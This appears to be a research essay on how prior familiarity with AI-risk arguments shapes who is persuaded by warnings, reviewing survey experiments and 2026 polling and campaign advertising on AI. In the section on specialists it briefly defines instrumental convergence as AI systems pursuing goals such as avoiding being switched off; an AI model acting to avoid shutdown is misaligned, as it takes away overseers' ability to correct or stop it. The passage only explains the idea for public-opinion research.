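The method also fails to separate familiarity from agreement. Someone who has read the arguments about AI risk and rejected them would list other threats, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and count as unaware, while someone who vaguely remembers a film about killer robots might count as aware. This is a serious flaw in a test of the persuadable middle, because the "aware" group would consist largely of people who already accept that AI is dangerous. If their views didn't change, researchers could mistake existing agreement for resistance to persuasion.

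Quinnipiac's 73 percent is no better as a measure of familiarity, because people can say they are concerned about a danger when a pollster first mentions it. A better question would ask how much someone has heard or read about arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity, with five answers ranging from "nothing" to "a great deal". Researchers would need to ask it before showing any message, since people who have just watched a warning may overestimate how much they had heard before.

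### How a poor measure can hide a peak or create one

A quiz on political knowledge would rank the software engineer who can't name her senator low and Nadia's neighbor high. Questions about news habits have the same problem, and even accurate answers would not show what a person had learned. Eom and colleagues found that people who followed news about the political and ethical side of new technologies were more supportive of AI research, so this audience may contain more enthusiasts than worriers.

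Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 quiz in which 5,154 American adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 percent, and random guessing between the two answers would be expected to score 50 percent. Unless many people lost marks by answering that they didn't know, the quiz did little to separate knowledge from guesswork.

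Guessing on a knowledge test can make moderately informed people look the most persuadable. If people guess at random on 12 true-or-false statements, about 61 percent will get between five and seven right, and another 19 percent will get eight or more. A researcher who defined "moderate knowledge" as five to seven correct answers would therefore put most of the guessers in the middle group. Suppose she then showed everyone a warning, and the people who knew least changed their views most, as the Bayesian account predicts. She would find the largest change among the "moderately informed", but that group would consist mainly of people who had guessed.

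In the Rutgers survey, 59 percent of adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 82 percent of daily users. But daily users averaged 49 percent on the quiz, one point above the average for all adults. A researcher who relied on self-ratings would therefore put many daily users in the top group, but one who relied on quiz scores would not.

People who use AI more also report having heard more about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91 percent of heavy users said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users were also less likely to expect AI to harm the country (29 percent, compared with 54 percent of non-users). Sorting people by how much they have heard would therefore partly sort them by how much they like AI. If the people who had heard the most then resisted a warning,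 researchers could not tell whether knowledge or enthusiasm was the reason.

People's reports of how much they have heard are also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.56 between spring and summer. Random error of this kind obscures a peak in the middle group far more than a steady rise or fall across groups, because it can move people out of the middle in either direction. The table shows the effect on two invented patterns of opinion change, in percentage points. It assumes that all the instability is error, that familiarity and error both follow bell curves, and that a researcher divides people into thirds by what they report.

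| | Least familiar third | Middle third | Most familiar third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: true change | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Peak: change the researcher would see | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Steady decline: true change | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Steady decline: change the researcher would see | 13.2 | 10 | 6.8 |

In the first pattern, the middle third really changes twice as much as the others, but the researcher sees a difference of only one point because more than half of the people she put in the middle belong in another third. She would still see about two thirds of the decline in the second pattern. She would need about 24 times as many participants to detect what remains of the first pattern's peak as reliably as the real one.

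The true error is probably smaller, because some people must have heard more about AI between the two interviews. Researchers can reduce the error by averaging answers to several questions. Four questions as good as Annenberg's, with unrelated errors, would preserve nearly half of the peak instead of a fifth.

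## What AI risk messages did to people with different prior familiarity

Researchers have tested warnings about AI on many thousands of people, but most have reported only the average response. The study that comes closest to comparing people like Irene, Tom and Nadia is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). It compared the audience's beliefs before and after a book talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI. He spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

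### A talk that moved newcomers most

Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better than other AI systems because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after. Each survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read before that day about arguments that advanced AI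 could threaten humanity's existence.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject. Across the sample, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Familiarity had no clear relationship with people's estimates before the talk, so a higher starting point probably doesn't explain why estimates changed so little among people who had heard a great deal.

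The pattern looks much like what Bayes' rule predicts for people with weak and strong priors. Suppose the audience understood Soares to put the danger at 95 percent, about 45 points above their average starting estimate. A 12-point shift then means that a person's prior had 2.75 times the weight of the talk, a 10-point shift means 3.5 times, and a 3-point shift means 14 times. On these figures, people who had heard a moderate amount had only slightly stronger priors than people who had heard a little, but those who had heard a great deal had much stronger priors.

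The formula can explain the fall in the experts' average only if the whole discussion, including the counterarguments, pointed to a lower estimate than the one they started with. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with those counterarguments. But the fall came from two experts, who each moved down by about 20 points, roughly one answer option. The other eight didn't change their answers.

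Average estimates moved most among people with a little or moderate familiarity. People with a little familiarity were more likely to raise their estimates, but judging from the percentages, those who did went up by about 20 points on average, compared with at least 25 points for those with moderate familiarity. A campaign might therefore prefer the moderately familiar group if it wanted to produce a few strongly worried people, and the slightly familiar group if it wanted to shift as many people as possible.

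Kestin and Soares also found that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80 points, among people with a little familiarity. This group became both more worried and surer of their answers, which could make the next message less likely to persuade them. Kestin and Soares did not report whether people who were unsure before the talk changed their estimates most, so their results don't show whether unfamiliarity or uncertainty made people easier to persuade.

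### Why the Harvard results cannot settle the matter

We can't tell from the Harvard audience whether people who know very little are less persuadable than people who know a moderate amount, because only one person had heard nothing. The two-point gap between people who had heard a little and people who had heard a moderate amount has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so the moderately familiar group could easily be the more persuadable of the two. The drop from 10 points to 3 among people who had heard a great deal is better evidence, since both groups had more than 30 members.

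The audience was also unusually worried about AI before the talk. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average estimate of 16.2 percent on a similar question, about a third of the audience's initial estimate. Ninety-three percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll.

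Someone who spends an evening hearing about human extinction is unlikely to resemble Irene, even if she has heard only a little about AI risk. She is more like Nadia's neighbor, who should also be easy to persuade under the receive-accept model. Both the Bayesian account and the receive-accept model therefore predict the Harvard result.

Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker wanted them to, although the surveys were anonymous. The main analysis also excludes 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. If these problems affected everyone equally, they would inflate all the shifts without changing the differences between groups. But newcomers may feel more pressure to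 agree with a speaker who knows far more than they do, which would exaggerate the decline.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for AI. The organizers compared the participants' views with those of control groups.

Asking people about their familiarity after the talk may also have helped create the pattern. Someone who was surprised by much of the talk might decide she had heard only a little before, while someone who recognized every argument, and so had no reason to change her estimate, might say she had heard a great deal. If people judged their familiarity this way, those who changed their estimates most would tend to report the least familiarity, even if what they had actually heard before made no difference.

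### Larger experiments that report averages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used control groups and a much larger sample. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and United Kingdom. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival, the harm it does now, or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

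Headlines about human survival increased belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the 0.31-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does.

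Hoes and Gilardi did not report effects separately by how much people had heard about AI risk, so the small average effect could hide a larger one among people with moderate familiarity. Their samples were large enough to make a comparison worthwhile. If the four groups were the same size, about 5,400 people saw either the headlines about human survival or no headlines. That is close to the 5,700 needed to detect an effect twice as large in the middle third of familiarity as in everyone else. But the three surveys did not all ask the same questions, which would make them harder to combine.

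*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, reports an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two or no article. The frightening article increased the share who rated the danger "extremely high" from 2 to 9 percent and cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level.

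So the article seems to have influenced many people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger completely. People in the middle of an opinion scale are not necessarily the most persuadable. Someone may choose "extremely low" because she has studied the arguments and rejected them, or because she has never taken the idea seriously enough to think about it. Only the first person has much knowledge to help her resist persuasion. The summary of the experiment does not separate people by familiarity.

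*Study Report*, by Travis M., comes closer to the right design. In this October 2025 experiment for the website Clearer Thinking, 403 Americans said how much they knew about AI before they were shown any information. About half, chosen at random, then read one-sentence definitions of 16 possible problems with AI, including superintelligence, job losses and deepfakes. The others read the same definitions and longer descriptions with examples.

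The longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. But both groups had read about the dangers, so the experiment measured the effect of extra detail, not of a first warning. And with only 403 people, a standard test would miss an effect as large as the average in Coppock's experiments almost half the time.

Travis M. found neither a linear nor a curved relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their level of concern, but did not test for a curve in how much people changed. People with moderate knowledge could still be the easiest to persuade, because two equally concerned groups can respond very differently to the same warning. The sample included only one person who claimed no knowledge of AI and ten who called themselves experts, so it had the same gaps at both ends as the Harvard audience.

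In a seven-country experiment on AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared people who rated AI's risks from 1 to 3 with people who rated them from 5 to 7, leaving out everyone who chose 4. Worried people cared more about safety when choosing between policies. But without the middle group, the comparison could not detect a curve, in which people in the middle differ from both sides, however large the sample.

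Campaign groups and consultancies have also tested warnings to find effective wording, as in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

There is a little evidence about people who are unsure about AI, though they aren't necessarily unfamiliar with it. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* followed people from 2022 to 2024, and some of them used ChatGPT during that time. Using it was associated with a more favorable view of AI in healthcare, mainly among people who had been uncertain at the start. The researchers didn't assign people to use ChatGPT, and those who tried it may already have been more open to it. Trying a useful product is also different from hearing that AI could end humanity. But the result fits the idea that uncommitted people's views are easier to change,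 however much they know about AI.

### How much answers change without persuasion

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 members of the American public in four polls, the largest of which had 500 participants. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity with little power, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the chance again.

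In the largest poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Many of these changes probably had little to do with the arguments. When people answered on a slider, for example, they changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't remember exactly where they had set it.

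One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Participants could reasonably find it a good argument about music, so its high rating doesn't prove that people can't tell good arguments from bad ones. But the result suggests that researchers should be wary of asking people how convincing a message was instead of measuring how it changed their views.

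These polls partly make up for the lack of a control group at Harvard. Similar shares of people changed their estimates, 35 percent in AI Impacts' largest poll and 39 percent at Harvard. But 83 percent of those who changed at Harvard (29 of 35) moved up, compared with 57 percent in the poll. Random changes should split more evenly between up and down, so most of the rise at Harvard was probably due to the talk or the social pressure that came with it.

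In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments beneath each argument and got the opposite result from its later polls. In this tiny sample, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but still moved up on average. However, they heard Soares respond, while the people in the poll saw objections with no reply. One reader of the poll suggested adding replies to see whether people would move back up.

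The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least, although campaigners often rely on it. This is probably because the text gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. Before reading anything, participants gave a median estimate of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent. Under the Bayesian formula, someone who starts at 24 percent and hears a credible estimate of 5 percent should become less worried. Because a warning can reassure people whose own estimates are higher than the one it cites, a study that compared groups by familiarity would need to record each person's initial estimate.

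AI Impacts did not include familiarity in its list of survey questions, so these polls could not show whether moderately familiar people responded differently from everyone else.

### Specialists who don't know the arguments

The Harvard survey included only ten self-described experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in AI. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research, then measured their views before and after randomly assigning each person one of four readings.

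Many of these specialists were new to the arguments about AI risk. Sixty-three percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those who knew less about the field.

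The least familiar specialists were also the least worried, so they had the most room to become worried and the fewest ready-made replies to the arguments. If unfamiliarity alone made people easy to persuade, the readings should have noticeably raised their concern. The four readings were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, and an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention threats to humanity. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different readings had similar effects.

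Field suggests that many specialists have a settled picture of AI as either a tool people control or an agent they may not be able to control. A machine learning engineer who has never read an argument about AI risk may still have a strong prior from years of watching models fail at simple tasks. If so, familiarity with AI risk is a poor measure of the strength of priors among people who know the technology well. Researchers would need to ask about both familiarity and the strength of priors.

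The sample was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two of these groups' answers after reading would have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, four times Coppock's average effect. Field also had answers from before the reading, which helps, but probably not enough to detect a typical effect, let alone differences between specialists with low, moderate and high familiarity. Field did not report how much each familiarity group changed.

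### Media tests from 2022 and 2023

The earliest tests are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles and videos about AI risk to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it more than articles did.

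Few participants had named AI as a likely cause of extinction before the test, so most were probably new to the idea. The rise of nearly 7 points may therefore show how a short warning affected a mostly unfamiliar public. It is weak evidence of how a warning would affect today's public, which includes people who have followed the debate for years. The study also had no control group and asked people the same question just before and just after a message, so participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

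Georgiadis found that estimates rose by 3 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. Those other levels presumably included both less and more schooling, so this could be a faint sign that the effect peaks at middle levels of education. But education is a weak stand-in for familiarity. Georgiadis also looked for differences by age, sex, country and field of work, and with so many comparisons there is a good chance of finding at least one difference by luck.

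The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items, again without a control group. It reported that average estimates rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points. By then, 12 percent of people named AI before seeing any of the items, and at least 80 percent in each survey had heard of ChatGPT. The effects did not obviously shrink as awareness grew, but the two tests were only four months apart and used different items.

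In a later pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short readings on AI risk, and 79 percent said afterward that it had made them more concerned. This result is even harder to interpret because Wilson did not measure their concern beforehand or use a control group that read something else, and 20 of the participants were friends or relatives.

### How a steady decline can become a peak

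At the Harvard talk, opinion change fell steadily as prior familiarity rose. The audience had chosen to attend, but once there they were effectively forced to hear the message, so the result does not show whose opinions would change most in the country as a whole.

Suppose that over a month of news coverage, the chance of seeing a warning as persuasive as the Harvard event is 20% for people who have heard a little about AI risk, 50% for people who have heard a moderate amount, and 80% for people who have heard a great deal. These chances are invented, but Kestin and Soares measured the shifts in the table.

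| | A little | A moderate amount | A great deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift among people who meet the message | 12 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| Chance of meeting it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average shift in the whole group | 2.4 points | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

Once reception is included, the moderately familiar group changes about twice as much as either of the others. Among people who receive the message, change declines steadily as familiarity rises. The scientists' broadcast produced the same pattern.

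The result depends mainly on the assumption that moderately familiar people are much more likely than newcomers to see the warning. In the example they are 2.5 times as likely. The two groups would tie at 1.2 times, because newcomers who see the warning shift 1.2 times as much. If newcomers' chance of seeing it rose from 0.2 to 0.45, their average shift would be 5.4 points and the peak would disappear. A broadcast that everyone watched would restore the steady decline of 12, 10 and 3 points.

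The assumption about the most familiar group hardly affects the result. Even if everyone in that group encountered the warning, they would move by only 3 points on average. They could move more than the moderately familiar group only if that group's chance of encountering the warning were below 0.3, as it might be for a report that circulates mostly among people who already follow the subject.

The peak would survive a fairly large sampling error. With these chances, newcomers would overtake the moderately familiar group only if that group's true shift were below 4.8 points, less than half of what Kestin and Soares measured. But even with better estimates of the shifts, we would still need to know who encounters the message, and we can't learn that from a survey of people who all came to the same talk.

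The example also assumes that people who come across a warning by chance would respond like people who chose to spend an hour on it. A 30-second news item would probably have a smaller effect on everyone. If all three shifts shrank by the same proportion, the peak would stay in the same place. But if newcomers needed the full hour to understand the argument and moderately familiar people didn't, the middle group's lead would grow.

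### A study that could decide

A study testing whether people in the middle change their views most would need to measure both who encounters a warning and how it affects them. Researchers could first survey people a week or more before showing them any message. The survey should include several questions about familiarity with AI risk, and separate ones about political awareness, knowledge of AI technology and how certain people are of their views. It should also record each person's estimate of the danger, to show how far it was from the message's position.

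The familiarity questions should separate at least three levels, and preferably five, because people who have heard nothing about AI risk may differ from people who have heard a little. Volunteers who have heard nothing are rare in these studies, so researchers would have to recruit more of them deliberately. Otherwise, the lowest group might consist mostly of people who have heard a little.

The researchers would randomly assign people at each level of familiarity to one of three groups. The first group would watch a warning about AI risk, and the second would watch something unrelated of the same length. The third would choose from a menu that included the warning, other news and entertainment. Comparing the first two groups would show how persuasive the warning is when people have to watch it. Comparing the second and third would show how much effect remains when people can avoid it.

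| View | Effect when everyone watches | Effect when people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately attentive people change most | Falls with familiarity, or peaks in the middle if newcomers can't follow the message | Peaks in the middle |
| The least informed change most once a message reaches them | Falls with familiarity | Depends on who chooses the warning, and could peak in the middle |
| Attention makes little difference to persuasion | About the same for everyone | Rises with familiarity |

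The table assumes that people who have heard more about AI risk are also more likely to choose the warning. A clear result in both comparisons would distinguish the third view from the first two, but those two could predict the same result. To tell those two apart, researchers could show a fourth group a message saying the danger is exaggerated and check whether well-informed people who resist the warning also resist that message.

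People are still more likely to see the warning when a menu offers it than they are in ordinary life. Irene may never open a news site that carries it. Researchers could reduce this problem by combining the experiment with records of what people in each group normally watch and read.

A follow-up a month or more later would show whether the change lasts, which is especially important because some earlier research found that persuasion wore off mainly among people with moderate political knowledge. Researchers should ask about policies and behavior as well as beliefs. In a randomized experiment, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* found that information about a possible harm to children's quantitative skills changed parents' beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations. Their demand for AI tools stayed almost the same, but their support for collective restrictions increased.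 A study that measured only one of these outcomes could reach a misleading conclusion about who responded.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose again that the average effect is 0.21 standard deviations and that the middle third moves twice as far as each of the other thirds. The comparison between the first two groups would then need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the middle third moves more than each of the others, not just more than their average. Using people's earlier answers would reduce this to about 5,600, if those answers predicted later ones as well as they did in Annenberg's surveys about AI's effect on the country.

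These figures assume that researchers can sort people correctly into thirds by familiarity. If measurement errors made the peak look half as large, researchers would need four times as many participants. They could offset this by using a message with twice the average effect, such as a longer video that answers common objections, but the result might then apply only to unusually persuasive messages.

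The choice group would need even more people, because many of its members would never watch the warning. In the reweighting example, the newcomers and the moderately familiar group differ by 2.6 points. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference would take about 17,000 people across the choice and control groups, or about 10,000 if the analysis also used people's earlier answers.

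Measuring only how many people choose the warning would be much cheaper. Fewer than 50 people at each level of familiarity would usually be enough to distinguish a 20 percent chance of choosing it from a 50 percent chance. Researchers could multiply those shares by the effects in the group that had to watch, as in the worked example. But they would have to assume that people who choose the warning respond to it like those who would avoid it, and testing that assumption is a main reason for including the choice group.

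A study on this scale would be expensive but feasible. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in three countries for an experiment on AI and jobs.

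## How louder and more partisan debate changes who can be persuaded

A voter who follows politics closely is easy to persuade about AI as long as she doesn't know where her party stands. A single election campaign can change that. Once her party's leaders take a position and the other party's leaders attack it, she hears two opposing messages and knows which one comes from her side.

### When leaders agree and when they split

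Zaller extended his model to a two-sided information flow, in which opposing messages on an issue circulate at the same time. A person's opinion then depends on the balance of the reasons she accepts. If she is more politically aware, she receives more messages from both sides and is better at noticing which ones clash with her party's position.

If both parties' leaders agree, the most aware people move furthest toward the shared message because they hear it most often and have no partisan reason to reject it. Zaller called this the mainstream pattern, and his best-known example is support for the Vietnam War in its early years. If the leaders split, the most aware supporters of each party move apart, which he called polarization. Less aware people move apart less because they hear little from either side and filter out less of what they do hear.

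The table illustrates both patterns with invented numbers. One message is a warning about AI, and the other is the reply that strict rules would let China take the lead. When leaders split, Party A backs the warning and Party B backs the reply. As in the earlier worked example, each message reaches 10 percent of people with low awareness, 50 percent of those with middle awareness and 90 percent of those with high awareness. People accept 90 percent of the messages that suit their party. Of the messages that clash with it, the low, middle and high groups accept 90, 60 and 10 percent. Each cell shows the number of reasons for caution that 100 people accept, minus the number of reasons against it. In the last two rows, the warning is louder and reaches 40, 80 and 100 percent of the three groups.

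| Situation | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties back the warning | +9 | +45 | +81 |
| Leaders split: Party A supporters | 0 | +15 | +72 |
| Leaders split: Party B supporters | 0 | −15 | −72 |
| Leaders split, louder warning: Party A supporters | +27 | +42 | +81 |
| Leaders split, louder warning: Party B supporters | +27 | +3 | −71 |

None of these rows peaks in the middle. When the two messages are equally loud and the parties are the same size, the average change across both parties is zero at every level of awareness, even though attentive people move a long way in opposite directions. When the warning is louder, the least aware people move most, with average changes of about 27, 23 and 5 at low, middle and high awareness. Among Party B supporters, only the least aware move much toward the warning, because they don't realize that their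 leaders oppose it.

The persuadable middle hasn't entirely disappeared. When the messages are equally loud, Party B's supporters accept the warning at rates of 9, 30 and 9 per 100, with the familiar peak in the middle. But they also accept the reply at rates of 9, 45 and 81. If an experimenter showed them only the warning, as often as they would hear it in daily life, people like Tom would be the easiest to persuade, but in the real debate, where they also hear the reply, the same people would drift toward the reply.

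### Which case AI fits in late 2026

Political leaders are partly divided. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders, while leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. This disagreement between a president and some executives is a weaker signal to voters than a disagreement between parties.

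As Curi (2026) recounts in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, and even its chief sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to drop it. In October 2026, a Democratic group began running advertisements that attacked four House Republicans for voting for the bill. Voters who saw them would learn that the parties disagree about regulating AI, although nearly every senator had voted to remove the provision.

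Ordinary Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about AI in June 2025. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces Pew's figures from that month and notes that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Democrats then became more worried than Republicans. The gap was small in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) and in a late spring poll by YouGov (2026), but it was large by September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Labow reports a similar gap in that month's AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development.

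| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| February–March 2026 | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

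The two questions about AI's pace make the fairest comparison. The gap between the parties grew from 5 to 22 points, mostly because fewer Republicans said AI was moving too fast. A change that large is probably more than sampling error. But different pollsters ran the two surveys and may have sorted Independents differently, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

Most of the September gap seems to come from Republicans being less worried than other people, since Independents were closer to Democrats. Republicans may have followed Trump after hearing him reject a slowdown, or they may feel reassured that someone they trust is in charge.

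Distrust of whoever holds office could also explain a change among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers a February survey in which Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats were becoming the more worried party at the same time, so their lower confidence probably reflects doubt that this administration would regulate well, not opposition to regulation. If so, a change of president could reverse some of these differences, as it did with concern about the federal deficit.

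### How weak the party labels still are

In the AP-NORC poll, Labow reports, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of the parties' own supporters trusted their own party more on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 84 percent of Republicans said their party would handle AI better. Voters overall chose Democrats by 51 to 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Party loyalty may look much stronger here than in AP-NORC's poll because almost everyone named one of the two parties, while AP-NORC's respondents could say "neither" or "both". Someone who backs her party only when a pollster makes her choose is unlikely to reject a warning just because the other party issued it.

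Republicans and Democrats also agree on some goals. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. Republicans cared more about competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. So partisans differ more over how fast AI should advance than over whether humans should stay in charge of it.

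*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found in its seven-country experiment on regulation that left-right ideology did not strongly predict which AI rules people preferred. The American gap may therefore owe more to what party leaders have said, or to who is president, than to a deep conflict between liberal and conservative values. Gaps of that kind can open and close quickly.

### Is the gap wider among attentive people?

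If party leaders are driving the split between Democrats and Republicans, it should be widest among people who follow AI news closely. Pollsters don't seem to have published that comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports answers by party and, separately, by how much people use AI. In February and March, 34 percent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of people who didn't use it. Those figures don't show whether the party split is wider among heavy users than among everyone else.

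If the 22-point gap on the pace of AI came entirely from the most attentive third of each party, the gap within that third would have to be about 66 points. That could mean about 95 percent of attentive Democrats and 29 percent of attentive Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Such a gap is possible but extreme, given how few people trust either party on AI. More likely, the split has already reached moderately attentive people like Tom, even if it is wider among people like Nadia's neighbor.

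A pollster could settle this by adding one question about how closely people follow AI news. If the gap were the same at every level of attention, the two-sided model would be a poor explanation. People might instead be judging AI by how they feel about Trump, which requires little knowledge of the debate.

### What the advertising was about

The model's predictions also depend on how prominent each message is. Spending on AI-related advertisements rose steeply in 2026, but most of it paid for messages about something other than AI risk.

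Data centers attracted the most advertising. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (NPR, 2026) counted more than $45 million of advertising that mentioned data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate by the end of August. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put the total at $173 million by late October, though it may have counted a wider range of advertisements. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes an analysis that found more than 700 candidates running digital advertisements on the subject.

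The AI industry also paid for advertising through super PACs, political committees that can accept unlimited contributions and campaign independently of candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation, received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, which wants safety rules, received $40 million from Anthropic.

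These networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups that Public First Action funded also changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience. A viewer would have learned a candidate's party but nothing about AI. Because each network supported candidates in both parties, even someone who looked up the funders would have struggled to tell which party favored stricter rules.

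| Advertising | Reported spending | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, to late October | $173 million | Electricity bills, tax breaks |
| "Tech accountability", July to October | About $60 million | Data centers, corruption, child safety |
| AI super PACs in the primaries | $50.7 million | Often the candidate, with no mention of AI |
| Democratic group in four House races | $4 million | Votes to block state rules on AI |

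Some advertisements probably appear in more than one row. The super PAC figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York congressional primary. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, so most Americans had little chance of seeing these advertisements in November's closest races.

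The second row comes from *The AI Election* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Tech Oversight. The group found technology messages in 136 races and said Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican ones. It searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", none of which refers to AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. A few of the advertisements warned about AI's dangers. The group was urging Democrats to keep using this message, so it had a reason to emphasize how popular the message was.

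NPR found that advertisements mentioning data centers from January to August had supported the two parties almost equally, with over $22 million for Republican candidates and more than $21 million for Democratic ones, so the debate may be less partisan than Tech Oversight's ratio suggests. Both parties mostly argued that data centers get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. Some of the difference arises because Tech Oversight counted campaigns instead of dollars, and Democrats ran almost twice as many separate advertisements. Tech Oversight also searched for more terms and covered the last weeks of the campaign, when Democrats may have pulled ahead.

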